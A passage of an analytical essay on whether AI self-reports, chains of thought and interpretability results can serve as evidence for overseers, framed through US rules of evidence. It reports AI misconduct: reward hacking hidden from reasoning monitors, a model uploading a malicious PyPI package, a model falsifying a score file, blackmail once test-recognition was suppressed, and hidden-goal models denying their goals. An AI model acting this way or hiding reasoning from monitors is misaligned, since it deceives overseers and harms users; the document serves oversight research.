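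The symmetry between denials and affirmations holds only when training explains both. If training pushed a model towards denial and it made the opposite claim anyway, that training wouldn't explain the claim. American courts reason similarly when they admit some hearsay because the statement was against the speaker's own interest. But in Šekrst's results, an instruction to ignore guidelines was enough to produce such a claim, so an overseer would first have to rule out the prompt as the cause.

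The argument applies fully to a model's statement that it has no hidden goals. A developer can at least repeat Šekrst's count on its own post-training data and disclose how many examples taught the model to write such denials. Outside overseers can't run this count themselves because the leading companies don't publish the data.

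## Is a chain of thought a log of the reasoning or a statement about it?

The self-reports in the last section were mostly answers to researchers' questions, but a model usually produces a chain of thought without being asked to explain itself. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. A chain of thought therefore resembles an automatic log, but it also consists of sentences, often in the first person, about what the model is doing and why, and those sentences can be false or leave things out.

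### The case for a log

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the earlier ones. If it writes in line five that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 13, it can use the 13 in line six. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing something down and reading it again, so a calculation with enough successive steps has to pass through the text.

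Developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't grade its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a chain, like activations, may contain things that training penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack". In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the chains of a stronger model, o3-mini, to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

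Models also seem to have limited control over what they write in their chain of thought. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes benchmarks that test whether models can follow instructions for their reasoning, such as to write it in Spanish. Models mostly fail, although they readily follow such instructions in their answers. If models can't easily control their reasoning text, it is hard for them to fake it, but this protection may not last, because larger models have more control. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

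### The case for a statement

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect many cases where it is low in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In one experiment, researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 learned to choose that position, and on some tasks their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent when this led them to wrong answers. Their chains of thought contained detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

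Another model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that used a value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards and produced the 0.8 because it would lead to 4, so what looked like a calculation was a justification of the hinted answer.

A chain of thought can also contain errors when the answer is right, which means some of the work must have happened outside the text. A model may write that a hypotenuse is 16, then use the correct value of 13 two lines later without noting the change. On hard competition problems, models have made nonsensical leaps and still reached the correct solution.

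Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning given, the chain must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness condition doesn't belong, because an accurate log of bad reasoning should show that the reasoning was bad. They partly concede this by calling soundness "not a strict requirement".

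### Reasoning the model needs

Some chains of thought are logs of the reasoning, and others are statements about it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model needs the chain when a task is too long to do in its activations. If the task is easy, the model may write a chain anyway, and the text may have little to do with how it got the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose results METR (2025) summarises, found that chains are more faithful when a model needs them to complete the task.

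A developer can test whether a chain of thought contributes to a model's answer by removing the chain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the entire chain with three dots and check whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the chain was not contributing to that answer.

A chain that passes this test can still be incomplete. A model that is reorganising a large codebase may need to write down which files depend on which, but it doesn't need to write down that it is skipping a test because nobody will check. Some harmful acts, such as deleting a log file with one command, need hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that where a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring its chains can catch some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety.

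### Payrolls and accident reports

Courts have long dealt with documents that are partly a log and partly somebody's account. Under Rule 803(6), the business records exception to the hearsay rule, a court can admit a payroll or a hospital chart without hearing from the clerk or nurse who wrote it. According to the drafters' notes, such records tend to be reliable because people check them regularly, keep them out of habit, and rely on them to run the business; an employee who is paid the wrong amount, for example, will complain.

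In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a train driver's accident report as a business record. The driver had signed it two days after his train hit a car at a crossing, and he died before the trial. The railway routinely took such statements after accidents, but the Court held that this was not enough to admit them, because their "primary utility" was "in litigating, not in railroading".

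| What Rule 803(6) requires | How a chain of thought compares |
|---|---|
| Somebody made the record at or near the time | The model writes the chain before the answer |
| The information came from someone with knowledge | Doubtful, because some causes of the answer may never reach the text |
| The business makes such records as a regular practice | A reasoning model writes one on nearly every task |
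| A custodian or a certificate establishes these facts | The developer could supply this |
| The opponent hasn't shown that the source, method or circumstances are untrustworthy | Depends largely on how the developer trained the model |

A firm's reliance on its records is a reason to trust only the entries it uses. Similarly, if a model writes down a wrong intermediate result that it needs, it will probably get the answer wrong and earn less reward, but leaving out a motive has neither effect. When a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, an overseer can therefore treat the intermediate steps much like a log, but should treat the model's remarks about why it is doing the task as statements that need separate support.

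### When training grades the text

The train driver made his statement knowing that his employer might end up in court over the accident. A chain of thought becomes more like that statement if training rewards or penalises what it contains. Korbak and colleagues warn that this can also happen indirectly. Because the same weights produce the chain and the answer, training that makes answers look good may make the reasoning look good too. If human raters see the chains, their preferences about them may also affect the reward.

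Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied directly to the written reasoning. From the start of the run to the end, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty was the likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning.

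If the model had produced 100 hacks at the start, the 26 per cent rise would have brought the total to 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention would have gone from 11 to 46. A reviewer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

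OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally graded chains of thought in training. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's chains to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research adds that future models could inherit obscured reasoning if developers use chains from affected models to start their training, though it notes that Anthropic's risk report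 doesn't depend much on chains being monitorable.

A developer's policy of not grading the reasoning is therefore, by itself, a weak reason to treat a chain of thought as a log. An overseer needs training records that show which graders could see the chains of thought, both for this model and for any earlier model whose chains it learned from.

A chain of thought may be slanted even if nobody graded it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's average reward, training can favour breaking it. Baum argues that training can then also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent reaches the convenient conclusion first and then finds reasons for it, even if the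 reward never depends directly on the reasoning. For instance, a model that tends to conclude that a rule doesn't apply would finish more tasks than one that stops.

This argument rests on incentives rather than an experiment, but a real incident fits it closely. Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Used as a log, the chain shows that the model wrote this during the upload. If a developer offered the same words as an excuse, an overseer would need evidence beyond the chain to decide whether the model had mistaken its situation or had written whatever let the task continue.

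### How hint tests work

Researchers can't compare a chain with the whole computation behind it, so they plant one cause and look for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
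3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it did.

Discussions of this question usually start with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. According to Young, Chen's team also used reinforcement learning to encourage a model to exploit hints, and it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

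Young tested twelve models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 answers that switched after a hint. The models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier result. But Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledging them, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the model improved. The provider may also have updated the model.

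Even on identical transcripts, the faithfulness rate depends on which classifier is used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study by Young, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the classifiers differed by more than 30 percentage points. A faithfulness rate quoted in a safety case is therefore incomplete without the hints and the marking rules.

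How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rate was 79.4 per cent for hints from an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for hints that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. Chance may explain part of this gap, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the hinted option without being influenced by the hint, and then it has no influence to acknowledge. The earlier-conversation hint led to only 650 switches in nearly 6,000 runs, so chance switches could make up a larger share of them.

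Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests don't distinguish an unfaithful chain from an incomplete one. No short text can include everything that influenced an answer. They replaced chains that had failed a hint test with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, so the chains had influenced those answers even though they didn't mention the hint. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the model's answer by changing what it writes in the chain.

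They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of sixteen chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90 per cent for a small Gemma model, though it stayed below half for two Llama models. When the hint was a metadata tag or a visual marker, extra samples hardly helped. An auditor may therefore learn something by rerunning a task, but not reliably.

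For a developer who relies on what chains of thought leave out, it matters little whether an omission is unfaithful or merely incomplete. Rule 803(7), a companion to the business records exception, covers missing entries. A missing entry in a hospital chart can help show that nobody gave the patient a drug, but only if staff regularly recorded such drugs. A developer who argues that its model's chains contain no mention of sabotage likewise has to show that the model regularly writes such things down. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50 per cent suspicion that a piece of work contains a shortcut, and finds no mention of one in the chain. The suspicion should fall only to about 43 per cent if the model mentions 25 per cent of its shortcuts, and to 20 per cent if it mentions 75 per cent. Both figures assume that the model never mentions shortcuts it didn't take.

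### Can a monitor use the chain?

Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it is shown. A chain of thought can leave out much of the reasoning and still be useful to a monitor if it includes signs of that behaviour.

Melody Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), built a set of tests for monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) groups them into three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, check that its behaviour changes, and see whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in its reasoning. A process test uses problems that the model can solve only by one of a few known routes. In an outcome-property test, researchers know some property of the output in advance, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used it. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains are generally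 easier to monitor. However, DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains than the ordinary Gemma model and was about as monitorable.

Van Deventer and colleagues used six of these tests to see whether models with more control over their reasoning text are harder to monitor. Across twelve models, the ability to add material or change the style was mostly associated with higher monitorability, but the ability to leave information out was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. A single score for control would hide this difference, so an overseer should ask for separate results for each ability.

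Monitorability results also belong to a particular monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how easily evidence about the model, the chain and the monitor gets mixed up. They begin by separating four tiers of access, according to what an overseer can examine:

| Tier | What the overseer can examine |
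|---|---|
| I | Activations and other internal computation |
| II | The raw chain of thought |
| III | A processed version, such as the provider's summary |
| IV | The explanation in a user interface or report |

They then distinguish four properties that a developer might claim:

| Property | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Some version of the reasoning is available | Access to the text |
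| Mechanistic faithfulness | The chain reflects the internal computation | Probes and tests that alter the computation |
| Behavioural monitorability | A monitor can detect the target behaviour | Accuracy on new cases, against a baseline |
| Mechanistic localisability | Researchers can isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour | Changes to that mechanism that alter the behaviour predictably |

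### A monitor that failed and one that succeeded

In their first case study, Li and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to find security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They trained probes to detect from its activations whether its reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on AUROC. These scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear, because the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own text, and classifiers given only the text did about as well.

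A more direct test neutralised the pattern that the vulnerability probe had found. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random patterns were neutralised. In 13 of the 27 cases where the model had originally identified a vulnerability, it no longer identified one. This suggests that the pattern affects the answer, although the difference in verdicts was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051) and only 36 of the 59 cases produced two readable verdicts to compare.

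A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the DeepSeek model's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet it matched the human labels in only 42 per cent of cases. Always choosing "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Two people who labelled DeepSeek-14B's analyses agreed with each other moderately well. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It once accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

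These figures exaggerate how badly such a jury would do in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately used a test set that overrepresents monitor errors. A jury with models from three companies also beat the baseline on two of the models when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest. Still, the study supports their main point. The jury had everything it needed, so its failure was not evidence that the chains were unfaithful.

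In the other case study, the DeepSeek model answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a note that a professor endorsed a wrong option. With the note, it gave the professor's answer on 112 questions, including 48 that it answered correctly without the note. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the note had swayed the answer in 22 selected cases, half of which were swayed, and was right about all 22.

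However, the monitor had the answer key. All the swayed answers were wrong and all the others were right, so it could have sorted them without reading the reasoning. Li and colleagues also tried seven times to locate where in the model the note had its effect, by copying activations from runs without the note into runs with it, but no attempt isolated a compact mechanism. The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the chains were faithful or useful.

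### Marking each link

Researchers often assume that visible reasoning is an account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and they estimate that 21.7 per cent depend on this assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should attach a licensing statement. It names the property claimed, the access tier and the text or activations examined, and lists each link between the model and the conclusion. The developer marks each tested link as supported or unsupported, and each untested link as assumed. The evidence licenses a conclusion only if it supports every link the conclusion needs. An unsupported link rules out a licence, while an assumed link makes the licence conditional, and the developer should specify how to test the assumed link.

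Their worked example imagines a university that wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. It uses the results of the professor experiment:

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model to chain | Unsupported | 73 per cent of the selected chains mention the professor, but the tests did not tie these mentions to the computation |
| Chain to answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed |
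| Chain and answer to monitor | Supported | The monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases |

On this evidence, the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It may treat the tutor's answers as based on the stated reasoning only if somebody tests whether they are. It should not present the chain of thought to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

A chain of thought needs a licensing statement much as an exhibit in court needs a foundation, and the lack of one doesn't prove the exhibit false. Li and colleagues likewise note that a link may be unsupported only because the tests were inconclusive. But they overestimate the monitor in their example. A tutoring service won't have an answer key for most of its students' questions, so "similar cases" excludes most of the cases a university would care about.

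The scheme also gives developers a reason not to test a link, because they lose the licence if the result is inconclusive but keep a conditional licence if they never run the test. An overseer can correct this by treating an assumed link as unsupported whenever the developer could reasonably have tested it. That would also fit the overseer's starting assumption that the system is unsafe.

### Summarised reasoning

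Many overseers outside the developer see only a summary of the raw chain, often written by another model. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-corrections, which a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was or introduce claims that the raw text doesn't support. They did not measure how often summaries do this.

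Young's results suggest that much of a model's reasoning can be missing from the text a user sees. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its chains and none of its answers. An overseer who saw only the answers would have missed most of these acknowledgements, although a final answer isn't a summary of the reasoning and the models hadn't been asked to report their influences there.

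Courts are similarly cautious about a report of a report. Under Rule 805, if one hearsay statement contains another, each needs its own exception. Rule 1006 lets a party prove the content of bulky records with a summary, but only if the other side can examine the originals. A summary of a chain of thought also has two layers, since it may misdescribe the raw text, which may itself misdescribe the computation. If a model mentions a shortcut in 75 per cent of the chains where it uses one, and the summariser keeps 80 per cent of those mentions, an overseer who reads only the summaries will see 60 per cent of the shortcuts.

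A faithfulness or monitorability score for the raw chains therefore doesn't apply to the summaries. The developer would have to test the summariser separately, ideally on chains that contain the kind of admission an overseer is looking for, and disclose the summariser's instructions and version. It should also keep the raw chains and let the overseer choose which ones to compare with their summaries. If the developer chooses them, the overseer has the same problem as when it is shown one transcript out of fifty.

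## Is an interpretability result an instrument reading or an expert opinion?

A chain of thought contains only what the model wrote down, so researchers also look for evidence in the model's activations. Overseers rarely see the activations themselves. They usually see a score, a labelled diagram or a paragraph of English. Each of these depends on choices somebody made in producing it, though how much varies a great deal.

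| Output | How researchers produce it | Where judgement enters | Closest thing in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved activations | Run the model and record its internal numbers | Which layers and words to record | A machine log |
| Probe score | Train a classifier on labelled examples, then apply it to new activations | The examples, their labels and the alarm threshold | A breath test |
| Labelled features and circuits | Break activations into components, name them and trace their connections | The names, and what the diagram omits | An expert's opinion |
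| Written description | Feed activations to a second language model and question it | The question, and whatever the second model learned in training | Another witness |

Saved activations are easier to authenticate than most logs. Anyone with the weights and the exact text can run the model again and should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

The overseer still has to check which model produced the activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, fed transcripts of Gemini agents into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to GLM's activations. That is a reasonable way to build a detector when Gemini's weights are secret. But the probes measured GLM's activations as it read Gemini's transcripts, so a developer who offered the results as a record of Gemini's internal state would be offering a record of the wrong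 model.

### How a deception probe works

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). For one probe, they gave the model true scientific statements, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at one layer while the model processed each statement, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

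The probes did well on kinds of deception that were not in their training data, such as a simulated trader concealing insider dealing, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chats, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still thought this wasn't good enough for a robust defence.

A deception probe resembles an instrument because the same activations always give the same score, whoever runs it. Unlike a thermometer, though, it responds to whatever separated the two sets of training examples, which may not be deception.

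### Rule 702 and one probe

The draft Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony to AI output. Under Rule 702, the party offering expert testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges also consider a method's known or potential error rate.

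Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, and it says no. The developer offers a low score from the Goldowsky-Dill probe to show that the denial is honest.

A probe's score helps the overseer only if it provides information that the transcript doesn't, and some probes fail this test. When Li and colleagues looked for reasoning steps in a DeepSeek model's activations, classifiers that used only the text did about as well as their probes.

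*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe on a model's activations can distinguish lies from honest denials when the transcript gives a text classifier no basis for doing so. The test used models that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false alarms.

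Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simpler method: they asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An overseer with access to these probabilities may therefore learn almost as much from them as from the activations, even when the model's written answer is a denial.

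The Goldowsky-Dill probe is weak on the requirement for sufficient data. Its two sets of examples contained the same true statements and differed only in the instruction, so it could have learned to recognise an instruction to be dishonest. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on far more varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games and assistants that misreported their own tool calls. They estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels were wrong. Performance on a separate sabotage test was still improving when they ran out of data. But most of the transcripts came from artificial settings, and only 5.5 per cent contained written reasoning, which frontier models produce constantly.

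### Error rates on unfamiliar data

The method's reliability depends on how well the probe works outside the conditions it was trained on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated these false answers from a normal assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But each kind of answer came with its own system prompt, the hidden instruction at the start of a conversation, so the probe could have separated them by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, the average AUROC across the fifteen characters fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

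They then designed tests that separated truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.170, so it usually rated the true answer as more deceptive. It apparently detected something closer to disobedience than dishonesty. Every earlier probe in the study failed at least one of these tests.

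von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that scored 0.976 with both answers under the same prompt and passed all the other tests. They added training examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer, so obedience no longer went with truth. As they acknowledge, they designed the data to remove the very confusions they tested for. Other confusions may remain, and they tested no conversation longer than one exchange.

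A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss many deceptive runs, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms for a reviewer to handle. On the Gemini transcripts, the *AgentDecept* probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a threshold giving 2 per cent false alarms, and 18.9 per cent at a threshold giving 1 per cent. If an overseer thinks a run is 50 per cent likely to be deceptive and the probe doesn't flag it at the 1 per cent threshold, that estimate should fall to about 45 per cent at best.

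Those percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the false-alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run, which may include many turns. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of twenty turns would have about a one-in-three chance of setting off at least one alarm at the 2 per cent setting.

The best recent results come from monitoring agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task that the user hadn't requested. On one set of scenarios, their strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a useful threshold of 1 per cent false alarms, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model they tested caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began.

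The text monitors were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had no access to the agent's reasoning, and the companies that run the leading commercial models blocked many of the monitoring requests. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data, which guarantees the 1 per cent false-alarm rate there. A monitor in use needs a threshold fixed in advance, so its false-alarm rate could differ.

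### Was the probe applied properly here?

An accurate probe can still give a useless reading. *Telling FIBS* trained one model to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. In enterprise conversations, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. In free-tier conversations, where the model behaved normally, the probe flagged 2 per cent of its denials of the same goal.

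An overseer who starts with a 50 per cent suspicion should lower it to about 6 per cent after a low score in an enterprise conversation, a much larger drop than any denial alone could justify. The same score in a free-tier conversation should leave the suspicion at 50 per cent. An auditor who didn't know about the two customer types could run the probe correctly in a free-tier conversation and report that the model was clean.

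Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. They offer a similar explanation for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The probe's AUROC for that model was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They take this as evidence that the model had not previously believed it had the goal.

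They may be right, since they built the probe to detect statements a model believes to be false. But the explanation does little to help an overseer, who wants to know about the goal regardless of what the model believes. It also makes the probe harder to prove wrong, because a researcher can explain any miss by saying the belief was absent.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe would probably fail Rule 702 if a developer offered it as proof of an honest denial. The newer probes are much easier to justify as alarms, provided somebody has measured their error rates on the model in question. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their eight models with hidden goals, so a developer can't assume that error rates measured on last year's model apply to this year's.

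### Names and diagrams

Researchers use a probe to look for something they chose in advance, and a sparse autoencoder to find out what else is there. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. A person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "deception". Another model then grades the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active.

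To make a circuit diagram, researchers trace which features influence which others as the model produces an answer. They drop the weak connections, group features that seem alike, and name the groups. Two careful researchers can make different choices at each step.

High automated grades for the labels on a model's features are weak evidence about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated grading gave their features scores similar to those from trained networks. A sensible-looking label may therefore reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass along. A developer can check for this by running the same labelling procedure on a randomised copy of its model.

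Circuits have the opposite problem, which is too many good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could support several interpretations. A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour is therefore a possible explanation, but another might do just as well.

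A labelled circuit is an expert's opinion, even if software drew most of it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. When somebody labels a feature "deception" after reading twenty passages, little more than that person's say-so connects the label to the data.

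### What a causal intervention adds

Researchers can test a label without relying on an expert's word by changing what the label describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with a tool called the Jacobian lens.

For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies the pattern of activations that tends to make the model output that word, immediately or later. The researchers built it by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, then averaging the effect over a thousand prompts. The lens gives a ranked list of words for new activations. These labels come from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to invent them.

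The words that appear in the lens are an instrument reading, but somebody still has to interpret them. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, Claude Opus 4.6 has to improve a system's performance score and instead edits the file that contains the score. The word "manipulation" appears in the lens as the model types the false values, and "realistic" appears as it decides to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the fake data plausible, which is an opinion about the reading.

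The swap experiments test whether the model uses the concepts that appear in the lens. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left the rest of the activations alone, the answer changed to "6".

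Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also considered whether the ant pattern might contain a trace of "6". If it did, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier, typically by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model was apparently using the animal to work out the number.

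A further experiment shows that a reading can mislead if it isn't checked with a swap. The model received a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language and answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed the foreign sentence. The model wasn't relying on the word for those last two tasks, even though it appeared in the lens.

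The same could be true of "deception". The word might appear because the model is deceiving somebody, or because it is reading an email about fraud. To find out which, an overseer should ask for an intervention on the disputed transcript, because a 70 per cent success rate on questions about animals and countries doesn't show what happened in a particular case.

Interventions can also undermine evidence that looks reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a well-known test where it discovers an executive's affair, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns behind these words, along with related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing patterns can also disturb a model in other ways, so the result is most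 convincing alongside a control that suppresses the same number of unrelated patterns.

A successful intervention doesn't rule out other explanations. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same small network. The lens also misses a good deal, because it only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens. But a swap at least tests the expert's opinion in a way that could show it to be wrong.

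### A second speaker

Some tools skip labels and diagrams and describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned language models into general-purpose describers of this kind. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under investigation with extra training, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers train the copy on about a million examples. It learns to answer questions about a hidden system prompt, classify texts, and guess the words before or after a given point, all from activations.
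2. They run the original model on a prompt and save its activations.
3. They write a question for the oracle that includes some placeholder symbols, and add the saved activations at those positions, scaled to match the numbers already there.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52.

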